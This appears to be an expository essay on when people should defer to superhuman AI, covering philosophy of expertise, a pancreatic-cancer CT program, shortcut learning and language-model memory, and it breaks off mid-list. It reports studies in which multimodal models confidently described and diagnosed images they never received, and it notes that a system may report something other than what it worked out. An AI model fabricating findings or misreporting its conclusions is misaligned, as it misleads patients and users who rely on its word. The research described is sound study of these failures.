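# Superhuman sensing, memory and reasoning as grounds for human deference to machines

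## What it means to defer to a machine that knows more

Epistemic deference means believing a claim because of its source, without working out for oneself whether it is true. People defer to doctors about a diagnosis, to tide tables about the sea and to a weather app about tomorrow, and would find it hard to live otherwise. Philosophers now ask whether, and when, machines warrant the same deference. The question applies both to programs that outperform specialists at a single task and to a possible future machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

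A medical scan gives an example of the narrow form. A woman has an abdominal CT scan for an unrelated complaint, and the radiologist reads it as normal. A program analyses the same file and reports a raised risk of pancreatic cancer. Nobody can point to anything on the image that supports this result, so looking again won't help the radiologist or the patient decide what to believe. One such program, from Mayo Clinic, flagged 73% of the early cancers in scans that radiologists had originally passed as normal.

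### The terms

*Epistemic superiority* means being better placed than someone else to find the truth about a subject, by having more evidence, using it better, or both. It depends on who is being compared, so a medical student can be epistemically superior to her uncle about kidneys but inferior to a kidney specialist.

An *epistemic authority* must be superior to the person who relies on it, and able and prepared to help them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, adopts a definition of this kind from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, who adds that the person must correctly recognise the source as an authority, and who ties authority to a particular person, subject, time and goal. Some older accounts also require an authority to hold beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, which would exclude most machines. Lange argues that the belief requirement must be wrong because some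 AI systems already seem to fill the role. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that the philosopher Rico Hauswald similarly counts AI as an authority in a functional sense, because the gap in knowledge, the opacity and the deference all resemble those between laypeople and human experts. Although the resemblance is real, it doesn't by itself show that people are right to defer to AI, since people also defer to quacks.

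An *oracle* is a source whose answers people accept as settling a question, though they cannot see how it reached them. The word describes how people treat the source, so even a coin can be an oracle if people let a toss decide.

*Calibration* is agreement between a source's stated confidence and how often it is right, so nine in ten of the claims that a calibrated source makes at 90% are true. It matters because deferring to an expert can mean adopting the expert's probability as one's own. In *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, Roussos (2020) gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 40% and a person who defers by setting her own degree of belief in rain to 40%. If the forecaster is calibrated, the person deferring doesn't need to adjust the number. Real experts are not perfectly calibrated, and Roussos concedes that deferring to them means treating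 them as if they were. He defends this on the grounds that laypeople don't know in which direction the expert's numbers err, and should still expect to do better with those numbers than with their own. However, a forecaster can be calibrated without giving any information about the particular day ahead, by announcing the yearly average chance of rain every morning.

### The argument for deference

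Set out in steps, the case for believing the machine runs like this:

1. The machine has more evidence bearing on the question than a person has.
2. It keeps more of that evidence, and has it available when the question comes up.
3. It draws better conclusions from the evidence.
4. So its answers are true more often than the person's.
5. Someone who wants to believe what is true does best to adopt the answer that is more likely to be true.
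6. So she should adopt the machine's answer.

*Facing AI*, a short abstract on trust in AI, gives much the same grounds for deference (a larger database, stronger reasoning and growing accuracy) but argues against the conclusion.

Step 5 looks like a truism, but simple arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose a machine is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions of some kind and a person is right on 70%. If she keeps her own view whenever they disagree, she is right 70% of the time. If she tosses a coin over each disagreement, she is right 80% of the time, and if she always follows the machine, 90%. She can do better than 90% if she can tell which disagreements are the ones where the machine is wrong, and most of the philosophical dispute is about whether people can ever tell.

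Nick Bostrom stated the argument in its most general form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 211), where he called it the principle of epistemic deference. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Bostrom writes that such a machine's beliefs are "(probably, on most topics) more likely than ours to be true", and that people should therefore defer to its opinion "whenever feasible". ("Belief" need not imply a mind here; a reader can substitute "output".) The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, a one-sentence summary that many readers will meet first, keeps "whenever feasible" but drops "probably, on most topics". The omission matters because Bostrom's wording allows for topics on which deference would be a mistake, although it gives no way to tell which topics those are.

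Bostrom was discussing how to choose the values that a superintelligence should pursue. He suggested that people who do not know what they truly want, or what is morally right, could hand part of the work of finding out to the machine. This is an unusually hard case for deference because a layperson can't wait to see whether a moral answer proves correct, as they could with a cancer prediction.

### Having more evidence, or using it better

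Steps 1 and 2 of the argument credit the machine with a different advantage from step 3. Ned Hall, a philosopher of science, named the two kinds of advantage in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), a paper about objective chance and how rational degrees of belief should follow it, and his distinction applies easily here. A *database expert* is worth deferring to because it has more evidence, and an *analyst expert* because it draws better conclusions from the same evidence. A neighbour who has just come in from the street is a database expert on whether it is raining, while a chess master looking at the same board as a beginner is an analyst expert on who is winning.

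The two call for different rules of deference. Let $P$ be a person's degrees of belief, $M$ the machine's, and $H$ the claim in question. For a database expert, whose evidence includes everything relevant that the person knows, the rule is the simple one:

$$P(H \mid M(H) = x) = x$$

Once she learns that the machine's probability for $H$ is $x$, hers becomes $x$ too. An analyst expert may lack some of what she knows. Call her evidence $E$. She should then defer to the probability that the machine gives to $H$ on the supposition that $E$ is true:

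$$P(H \mid E \text{ and } M(H \mid E) = x) = x$$

Before a doctor defers to a program that reads scans, she must give it the relevant information she has. Suppose the patient's mother and brother both had pancreatic cancer, but the program has only the scan. However well it reads scans, she would ignore evidence if she adopted its estimate unchanged.

Superhuman sensing and superhuman memory make a machine a database expert. Superhuman reasoning makes it an analyst expert. The scan program sits a little awkwardly between them, since it and the radiologist have the same file, but the file contains patterns that the human eye does not register, so in practice the program works from more evidence. The distinction also bears on what a person can do when she has doubts. A database expert can sometimes hand over the missing record and let her judge it for herself. With an analyst expert there may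 be nothing to hand over, because she has had the evidence all along and could not see what followed from it. (Whether her own reasons should drop out altogether once the machine has answered, which philosophers call preemption, or stay in the balance beside its verdict, as the total evidence view holds, is a further dispute.)

### Only a doctor can tell a doctor

Everything so far assumes that the person knows the machine is superior. It doesn't explain how she could find out. Plato discusses the same difficulty with doctors in the *Charmides* (170d–171c). Critias has just defined temperance as knowing what one knows and what one does not, and Socrates asks whether this knowledge would let a man tell a real doctor from a pretender. Medicine, he reasons, is knowledge of health and disease, so anyone who wants to test a doctor must judge whether what the doctor says about them is true and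 whether the treatment is right. Nobody can do that without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can examine a doctor, and that a man will distinguish "only one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can" (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927).

Socrates also describes how people would benefit from the missing skill. They would leave alone what they did not understand, find those who did, hand the matter over to them, and so live without error. This account is about twenty-four centuries old and very nearly the argument for deference, but Socrates concludes that nobody has the knowledge it would require.

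A patient who doubts one human doctor can ask another. But a machine that surpasses every specialist in a field has no human fellow craftsman, so on Plato's terms only another machine would be equipped to examine it.

### What a novice can go by

*Experts*, by the epistemologist Alvin Goldman (2001), gives a more hopeful answer to Plato's problem. The paper responds to John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman grants that the novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but argues that she may have her own reasons for thinking the expert has good ones. He lists five kinds of evidence that could give her such reasons when she must choose between two experts who disagree. The patient whose radiologist disagrees with a program is in roughly that position.

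Experts often support their conclusions with statements that Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice has no way to assess their truth. But the novice can still watch two experts argue. If one rebuts every point and the other never rebuts any, that is some sign that the first knows the subject better, even if the novice can't judge the rebuttals. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. This warning applies especially to language models, which can produce any number of arguments and are almost as fluent when they are wrong as when they are right. A scan program that outputs only a risk figure gives the novice no arguments to compare.

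*Agreement from other experts.* Numbers count for less than they seem to, and Goldman proves it with Bayes' theorem. The strength of an expert's word is a ratio: how probable it is that she would assert the claim if it were true, divided by how probable it is that she would assert it if it were false. Say that these are 80% and 20%, a ratio of 4. A novice who began at even odds should move to 80%. A second expert, $Y$, who agrees with the first, $X$, multiplies the ratio by

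$$\frac{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ asserts } H,\ H \text{ true})}{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ asserts } H,\ H \text{ false})}$$

If the second expert is just as reliable and reached the view independently, the factor is again 4, and the novice should go to about 94%. If the second is a disciple who repeats whatever the first asserts, the factor is 1 and she should stay at 80%, however many disciples there are. The same is true of a disciple who only sometimes agrees, as long as he is as likely to go along with a mistake as with a truth. Anyone can run a thousand copies of one model, but their agreement adds little because the copies are close to Goldman's disciples. Different models that learned from overlapping data fall somewhere between disciples and independent experts, and a novice has little chance of working out where.

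Appraisals by other experts include degrees, licences and ratings. For a machine, the counterparts are a regulator's clearance, a published evaluation or a benchmark score. People have to supply these, since a machine's rating of itself is only another assertion. Goldman points out that credentials ultimately rest on agreement, because certifiers pass candidates who have mastered what the certifiers consider fundamental. This works while the examiner knows more than the candidate. After that, the examiner faces the layperson's problem in the *Charmides* of judging expertise they don't have.

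*Interests and biases.* Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues examined published research on new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Lange sees it as an advantage of AI systems that they work free of social and economic pressure, but their makers are subject to that pressure. A novice can often find out who built a program and who profits from it, but she can learn less about how it works.

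Goldman thinks that a source's *track record* may be the novice's best evidence. Even when she cannot answer a question herself, she may be able to check the source's answer later. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to. A source that is repeatedly right about such things before ordinary people can check them must have some way of knowing that they lack. Of the five kinds of evidence, this is the one that a machine supplies best. A human specialist needs years to build a record, while researchers can run a program over old scans whose outcomes they already know, as Mayo Clinic did to arrive at its 73%.

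So the situation is better than Socrates made it out to be, at least for questions that time eventually answers.

### Two premises the argument leaves out

Even a novice who has satisfied herself that the machine is superior needs two further premises before she reaches the conclusion in step 6.

The argument for deference works only if a machine's superiority on some questions extends to the one being asked. A track record covers past questions, and the user's question is new. Lange therefore makes validation a condition of deference, and says the user should hold back when a claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, which he calls domain mismatch. The Mayo Clinic team went some way towards meeting this condition by testing on scans from several institutions and imaging systems. But it still takes an expert to judge whether a particular patient and scanner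 fall within the tested range. The wider a machine's competence, the easier it is to skip that check, and superiority "on most topics", in Bostrom's phrase, doesn't establish superiority on any particular topic.

The argument also needs the machine to report what it has found. Goldman holds that the hearer has to establish sincerity as well as ability, and Jäger's definition of authority includes the same requirement in the word "prepared". This premise adds almost nothing for the scan program, because the risk figure *is* the finding and no separate step could produce something else. But a system that composes sentences can output something different from what it has worked out. Steps 1 to 4 don't rule this out, because evidence, memory and reasoning all concern how good its internal estimate is, and the person who defers gets only the output. Bostrom's principle depends especially heavily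 on the reporting premise, because he warns in the same book against assuming that a superintelligence would share human values such as benevolent concern for others.

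## Machines that sense what people cannot

Step 1 of the argument for deference is the claim that the machine has more evidence than a person, and one way to get more evidence is to sense more. A machine can detect things that people have no sense organ for. A CT scanner measures X-rays that it sends through the body from many angles, and a heart ultrasound machine uses echoes far too high-pitched to hear. A machine can also make finer distinctions than people can in something they both sense. A computer can read the thousands of shades of grey in a CT file, but a radiologist can tell apart far fewer on a screen and so looks at one band of brightness at a time. Finally, a machine can detect a pattern that is too faint or too spread out for people to notice, even when every part of it is visible. Mayo Clinic's program for early pancreatic cancer does this with the texture of the pancreas.

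When a machine detects signals that people can't sense, or differences too fine for them to see, engineers can usually make these visible. They can turn X-rays into a picture, or stretch a narrow band of greys across the whole range of the screen, so that a radiologist can look for herself. They can't do the same for a faint pattern that a machine finds in the picture, because the radiologist already has the picture.

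### A cancer in a normal scan

The Mayo Clinic program is called REDMOD, short for Radiomics-based Early Detection Model. Sovanlal Mukherjee and colleagues described it in the journal *Gut* in April 2026. Radiomics means turning a medical image into a large set of measurements. The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans* describes the steps. REDMOD first outlines the pancreas and computes 968 measurements of the tissue inside it. During development, the team cut these to 40, keeping those that best separated cancer from non-cancer and overlapped least with one another. Two kinds of statistical model then combine these 40 measurements into a risk score. Nine in ten of them come from versions of the image that a filter has split into coarser and finer detail, so the program works mostly from small irregularities of texture at several scales.

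Researchers usually measure how well such a score works by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen scan with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. REDMOD's AUC was 0.82 with the filters and 0.74 without them.

The scans came from 219 people who were later diagnosed with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common form of pancreatic cancer, and from 1,243 people who were not. Radiologists had judged all 219 scans from the cancer group clear at the time. *Offers potential to shift diagnosis to early stage, treatable disease, say researchers*, a press release from the publisher, BMJ Group, dates 87 of these scans to between 3 and 12 months before diagnosis, 76 to between 12 and 24 months, and 56 to more than two years. The team trained the program on 156 scans from the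 cancer group and 813 from the other group, then tested it on the remaining 63 and 430.

The team could check the program's answers because, by the time of the test, doctors had diagnosed the cancers by ordinary means and the comparison group had gone at least three years without cancer. The program flagged 73% of the 63 cancer scans, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Two radiologists who read the same scans without knowing the outcomes flagged 38.9%. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the program flagged 68% of the cancers and the radiologists 23%, though the team warned that these subgroups were small.

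Hall (2026) notes in *Can a Radiomic AI Model Facilitate Earlier CT Detection* that the radiologists, though specialists in the abdomen, had only three years' experience after residency. They also raised fewer false alarms than REDMOD. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* reports that they correctly cleared an average of 92.2% of healthy people (their specificity), compared with 81.1% for REDMOD. Any detector can find more cancers by flagging more people, so a fairer comparison would raise REDMOD's threshold until it gave as few false alarms as the radiologists. Its lead in sensitivity would then probably shrink.

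The radiologists evidently saw some sign of the cancers, even though no mass was visible. They flagged 38.9% of the people with cancer and only 7.8% of those without, and the two rates would have been about equal if the cancers had been wholly invisible to them. This doesn't quite fit the claim by Ajit Goenka, the study's senior author, in GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* that the relevant information "exists below the threshold of human visual perception". REDMOD is more sensitive than the radiologists were, but part of its advantage may lie in patterns that people could learn to notice.

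An earlier program by Mukherjee and colleagues scored even higher. *Potential of artificial intelligence in the risk stratification for and early detection* reports an AUC of 0.98 on scans from 155 people who later had cancer and 265 who didn't. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the earlier program was tested on different data and relied on manual outlines of the pancreas. But the later score comes from a larger study with a smaller proportion of cancers, which is closer to what a clinic would face.

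### What an alarm is worth

None of these figures is the chance that a patient whose scan REDMOD flags has cancer. That depends on how common the cancer is among the people scanned. Suppose it is 1%. With the test set's sensitivity of 73% and specificity of 81.1%, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.73 \times 0.01}{0.73 \times 0.01 + 0.189 \times 0.99} \approx 0.04$$

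About 4% of alarms are true. Some accounts of the study give a specificity of about 88%, which comes from a separate public collection of scans from 80 people. At that specificity, about 6% of alarms are true. The 95% confidence interval for specificity in the test set runs from 75.2% to 93.1%, which would make about 3% to 10% of alarms true. In the test, more than a third of alarms were true because 63 of the 493 scans were from people with cancer.

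The same arithmetic for the radiologists gives a less expected result. Here is what would happen to 10,000 people, of whom 100 have an early cancer, if both performed as they did in the test:

| | REDMOD | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 73 | 39 |
| Cancers missed | 27 | 61 |
| False alarms | 1,871 | 772 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Chance of cancer after an all-clear | 0.34% | 0.66% |

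A radiologist's alarm is slightly more likely to be true than REDMOD's. Goldman's ratio for the strength of an expert's word is about 5 for a radiologist's alarm and about 3.9 for REDMOD's, though the test included only 63 cancers, so the difference could easily be chance. REDMOD's advantage is that it misses fewer cancers, which makes its all-clear more reliable. It also raises about 32 extra false alarms for each extra cancer it finds.

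A patient who defers to REDMOD's alarm should therefore conclude that her risk has risen from 1% to about 4%. About 24 in 25 patients who concluded from the alarm that they had cancer would be wrong. Goenka describes the alarm as additional information for the doctor, which could lead to closer monitoring, other kinds of imaging, or an internal ultrasound with a tissue sample. But he concedes that there is still no agreed procedure for people the program flags, whereas breast screening has one for borderline mammograms.

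According to *Artificial intelligence detection of pancreatic cancer*, the rarity of the disease is also why the US Preventive Services Task Force advises against screening adults who have no symptoms and no known high-risk features. An alarm is more likely to be correct in a group at higher risk, such as people with a strong family history. If 3% of those scanned had cancer, about 11% of alarms would be correct. Nobody has yet measured how REDMOD performs at the cancer rates a clinic would see.

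### Right answers from the wrong signal

A machine can also be right because it relies on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but is not what the machine is supposed to detect. If most of the cancer scans in a collection came from one hospital, a program could score well by recognising that hospital's scanner. It would fail on scans from other hospitals, and nobody could have predicted this from the score.

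In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed how easily neural networks learn shortcuts. They trained ordinary image-recognition networks on knee X-rays to predict which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer. The networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Knees don't show what people like to eat or drink, but X-rays carry traces of other things, such as the clinic that took them, that correlate with people's habits.

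It can be much harder to tell whether a machine has found a shortcut when the target is less absurd. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists generally believed this to be almost impossible. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, up to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. Networks trained on chest X-rays from one hospital system did nearly as well on those from another.

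The team then looked for simpler explanations. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55. The patients' recorded diseases reached at most 0.61, as did breast density and age on the mammograms. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for the images. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, to take out information about bone density, made little difference. In most cases one ninth of an image worked almost as well as the whole. The networks still performed well after the team filtered out so much of the coarse structure that its own radiologists could no longer tell they were looking at an X-ray.

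This is good evidence that the networks respond to something people can't see. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal category, so the networks can't be detecting it directly in a lung. They must be using physical or technical features that correlate with the race patients report. The experiments rule out several candidates as the full explanation, but nobody can list all the others.

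Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, show that a network can appear to detect race by detecting features associated with it, such as sex. They trained networks on heart ultrasound videos and tested them on data from two hospital systems. The networks predicted sex well, with an AUC of 0.85 at the second hospital system, but race only weakly, at 0.63 to 0.71. The team then varied the mix of patients in the training data. At the extreme, every White patient was a man and every other patient was a woman, so a network that had learned to tell men from women would seem to have learned to tell race. As the mix approached that extreme, the AUC for race rose to about 0.85, much the same as for sex. It was 0.57 when the team balanced the sexes. A simple statistical model that used only a list of the patients' other illnesses,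 without images, predicted race with an AUC of 0.62.

So a hidden imbalance in the training data is enough to make a network seem to sense something people cannot. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened with the X-rays, and Duffy and colleagues say that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of image. The patients in the X-ray collections did differ in age and sex between racial groups, but the networks did about equally well for men and women and at different ages. One of Gichoya's results suggests that imbalance did play a part. After training on data with an equal spread of diseases across the groups, a network's AUC was 0.75, well below the usual figure, though balancing a dataset often means discarding part of it, which could also lower the score. Researchers still don't know what the X-ray networks detect.

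This matters for diagnosis, because a program that can recognise race might use it as a shortcut. Gichoya and colleagues found that they could recover race from the internal features of a network trained only to detect disease. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, reply that this doesn't show the network uses race. They give the example of coloured shapes plotted on a chart by two numbers. One weighting of the numbers separates blue from orange, and another separates crosses from circles. A program that sorts by colour needs both numbers, so anyone could recover the shapes from them, but the program doesn't use shape in its answers. A machine's ability to work something out from an image is therefore poor evidence that a particular answer depends on it.

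These worries apply less to REDMOD than to the knee X-rays. Its developers matched the comparison group to the patients by age, sex and date of scan, and used scans from several hospitals. But the age matching was loose, since BMJ Group gives an average age of 69 for the patients and 64 for the comparison group. Networks can estimate age from medical images, so a program that partly measured how old a pancreas looked would seem better at finding cancer than it was. The figures reported for the outside collections are for specificity, so they show that REDMOD doesn't raise many more false alarms on unfamiliar scans, but not that it finds the cancers in them.

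Another reason for caution is that REDMOD may be partly detecting a lasting feature of people at high risk, present before any cancer. A growing cancer ought to become easier to detect as diagnosis approaches, but REDMOD found 75% of cancers in the last year before diagnosis, 75% in the year before that and 68% earlier still. A lasting feature would produce roughly this pattern, though with so few cases it may be due to chance. The program gave the same answer on 90–92% of repeat scans taken some months apart. BMJ Group treats this as a sign that the changes reliably indicate disease, but a lasting feature would give stable answers too. Detecting such a feature would still help doctors decide whom to watch, but it would be wrong to tell a patient that the program had detected her cancer.

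### Answers without an image

REDMOD can't produce a score without a scan, because it calculates the score from measurements of the scan. General-purpose AI models that accept both text and pictures can answer questions about a picture they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked several of these models 200 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, should have pointed out that the picture was missing, but on average they described it without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the team added instructions commonly used in testing, most models did so 90–100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call this the mirage effect.

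The team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose chest X-rays, brain scans, heart traces, tissue slides and skin photographs that didn't exist. The model invented diseases clearly more often than normal results, and among the most common were heart attack and melanoma, which call for urgent treatment. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore get a confident diagnosis of skin cancer.

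The models' scores without images also cast doubt on the tests that people cite as evidence of their expert vision. These tests, called benchmarks, are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their scores when the team removed the images. That figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, a model that scored 75% with the images could keep two thirds of that score by guessing at random.

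In another experiment, which is harder to discount, the team took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on the public questions and answers from ReXVQA, the largest benchmark of questions about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, the model beat every leading model in the comparison. It also beat human radiologists, who presumably looked at the images, by more than 10% on average. It succeeded because many of the answers could be guessed from the wording of the questions and the habits of the people or software that wrote them. Its written explanations were also hard to distinguish from those of a model that had seen the X-rays.

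To guard against such giveaways, testers usually tell a model that the picture is missing, ask it to guess, and discard the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues found that this catches too few questions, because without the pictures GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when it answered as if they were there. They propose removing the images without comment and discarding every question that any of the models being compared still gets right. On three benchmarks, this removed about three quarters of the questions. On MicroVQA, which tests understanding of microscope images, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

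That fall also exaggerates the problem. MicroVQA offers up to five answers to each question, and if three models guessed independently at random among five, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. Many of the discarded questions may therefore have been sound ones that a model happened to guess. The remaining questions are unusually hard, because all three models got them wrong without the image. Asadi and colleagues say that the new scores are good only for comparing the models with each other, and they don't claim that the models never use images.

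The models in these experiments date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the rates may no longer hold. They have not necessarily fallen, though, since in some cases the newer version of a model showed the effect more often than the older one.

### Checking a sense one does not have

The simplest check is to wait for the outcome, as with Goldman's eclipse, and REDMOD's developers relied on it. Waiting works well for confirming cancers that eventually cause symptoms, but less well for identifying false alarms. According to Goenka, the disease begins 10 to 15 years before diagnosis, so a few of the people counted as healthy after three years may already have had it. Waiting also does not help a patient who has to decide now.

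People can get an answer sooner by using a second instrument. In *Do We See Through a Microscope?* (1981), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked what entitles biologists to believe in structures that only a microscope shows. One of his examples is a pattern of tiny dark bodies in blood platelets, which appears under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, although the two rely on quite different physics. If the bodies were artefacts, two unrelated processes would have had to produce the same artefacts in the same places, and Hacking thinks it absurd to believe in such a coincidence.

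The argument depends on the instruments being independent. Gichoya's team obtained similar results on the same chest X-rays from networks of several designs, but those networks shared their training data, so they are closer to Goldman's disciples than to Hacking's two microscopes. A chemical test would be a better check. Tatjana Crnogorac-Jurcevic, a pathology researcher who was not involved in the REDMOD study, told Live Science that her group is developing a urine test for early pancreatic cancer. If that test and REDMOD flagged the same people more often than age and other known risks would predict, both would be more credible.

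Even so, the check would be weaker than Hacking's, which is convincing largely because the dark bodies match in position. REDMOD gives a single score for the whole pancreas, because the early scans showed no visible tumour that its developers could have used to train it to find a location. A second instrument could therefore confirm that something is wrong, but not that both had detected it in the same place. Nor can a doctor who wants a tissue sample use the score to decide where to put the needle.

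Paul Humphreys, another philosopher of science, discusses a different check in *Extending Ourselves* (2004). People can test an instrument where its range overlaps with that of their own senses, and then rely on it beyond that overlap. Someone who doubts a telescope can point it at a distant building, walk over, and see whether the building looks as the telescope showed it. For pancreatic cancer, the overlap is the scans that radiologists read well. Radboudumc's *Diagnostics for pancreatic cancer improve with the help of AI* describes a test of this kind on a confidential set of scans from nearly 400 patients. The AI was right on 92% of them and the radiologists on 88%.

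A program that failed on scans where people can see the tumour would deserve no trust on harder ones. But success on those scans carries over less safely than it does for a telescope, whose lenses bend light the same way whether it points at a building or at the moon, for reasons people understand. A trained network may rely on the tumour itself when it is visible and on something else when it isn't, so tests on visible tumours may not show how well the network detects the ones people cannot see.

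Waiting, second instruments and overlap all test whether a machine's answers are right. A tester can check whether the answers come from the supposed source by removing that source. This takes almost no effort and no expertise in radiology. If a model's answers hardly change when the X-ray is missing, it wasn't using the X-ray. But passing this test shows only that the model depends on something in the image. The beer-predicting network would presumably pass, because it needs the X-ray to identify the clinic that took it.

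Hill's experiment suggests a further test, which is to train the same kind of program on the same images to predict something the images cannot contain. If the program succeeds, the images carry shortcuts, and a similar score on the real target is no longer impressive. For REDMOD, a tester could check whether its 40 measurements also predict the day of the week on which a patient was scanned. Choosing the target is the hard part, because testers can be wrong about what an image cannot contain. Before Gichoya's study, many radiologists would have suggested race.

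## Machines that hold more than anyone can remember

Someone who read eight hours a day for sixty years would read fewer than three billion words, while developers train large language models on trillions. This difference is weaker support than it seems for step 2 of the argument for deference, the claim that the machine keeps more of the evidence and has it available when the question comes up. Training leaves no copy of the text for the model to consult, and the model may fail to produce even a fact it has retained when someone asks for it.

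A model can draw on three stores of information. Its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has retained from its training text. Its *context window* holds the text of the current session, such as the user's question, an attached report and the answer so far. Many models can also *retrieve* documents by searching the web or a private archive. These stores fail in different ways, but an answer looks much the same whichever one it came from.

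### Facts in the weights

John Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that each adjustable weight stored about 3.6 bits. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights could hold about 450 gigabytes. Leading developers train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly a hundred terabytes, so such a model cannot keep most of the detail. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) distinguishes errors about facts a model never covered from errors about facts it stored too coarsely to reproduce. In its experiments, errors rose as more unrelated facts had to fit into the same number of weights.

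A language model computes its answer from the question rather than looking the fact up in its weights, so it can get one question about a fact right and another wrong. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models without outside tools. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and asking it to continue. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking plain questions in both directions. For example, a model might correctly name the club where Oasis played their first gig, but not the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

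The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% directly, and 11–12% even when they could work through intermediate steps first. Rare facts were harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. But of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones.

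Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions. The truncated passages averaged 116 words and may have helped models guess, though the team tried to exclude guessable facts. Wikipedia favours fairly prominent facts, so the 95–98% figure does not measure how many other facts models have stored.

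*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4o could often pick an academic paper's correct author list from four options when it couldn't produce the list unaided. The model scored far above the 25% expected from guessing, even when the researchers made the wrong lists harder to rule out. A user who suspects an error may therefore get a better answer by giving the model several candidates to choose from, if she knows enough to think of any.

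Further training can also make a model lose a correct fact. Developers often train a model on its own worked answers, which can contain false statements even when they end correctly. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tested whether models learn these false statements. On a small sample of 39 multiple-choice questions that offered both the truth and the model's own earlier falsehood, the model chose the truth 27 times before the training and 15 times after one pass through it, while it chose the falsehood 8 times before and 14 times after.

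### Text in the session and text from a search

The context window holds less information than the weights but keeps it word for word. Leading models accept up to about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. The model reads this text through *attention*, which weighs each earlier token when computing the next one.

A model can have the exact words available and still fail to use them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested models by hiding one relevant sentence in a long text and asking a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, the sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly when the text was short, but 69.7% when it ran to 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models scored less than half their short-text scores at that length.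 Newer models have probably improved, but the result shows why a context window's advertised size overstates how much text a model can reliably use.

Models also adopt errors from their context window. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared small models that use attention with similar ones that don't. Those without attention were no better at recalling facts, but they were less likely to adopt a misleading statement from the window. The window also includes the model's own answer. In three other models, replacing the first error in a long answer halved the number of errors that followed, whether or not the replacement was true.

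Retrieval gives a model access to far more text than either of the other stores, but a search puts only a few documents into the context window. If the search misses the right document, the size of the archive doesn't help. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) notes that even with perfect retrieval, a model may misread a document, or fail to resolve a conflict between two documents or between a document and its weights.

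### Why a model invents a birthday

A *hallucination* is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ask why training on so much text doesn't prevent hallucinations. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January on three attempts, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

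Their explanation starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to produce text with the same frequencies as its training text:

1. Some of the training text states people's birthdays, so the model learns to state birthdays about as often.
2. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one that it has never seen.
3. The share of birthday statements that appear exactly once in the training text estimates how often a new statement would concern someone who isn't in that text at all. (The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the birds on a birdwatcher's list appear there only once, she has probably missed many species.)
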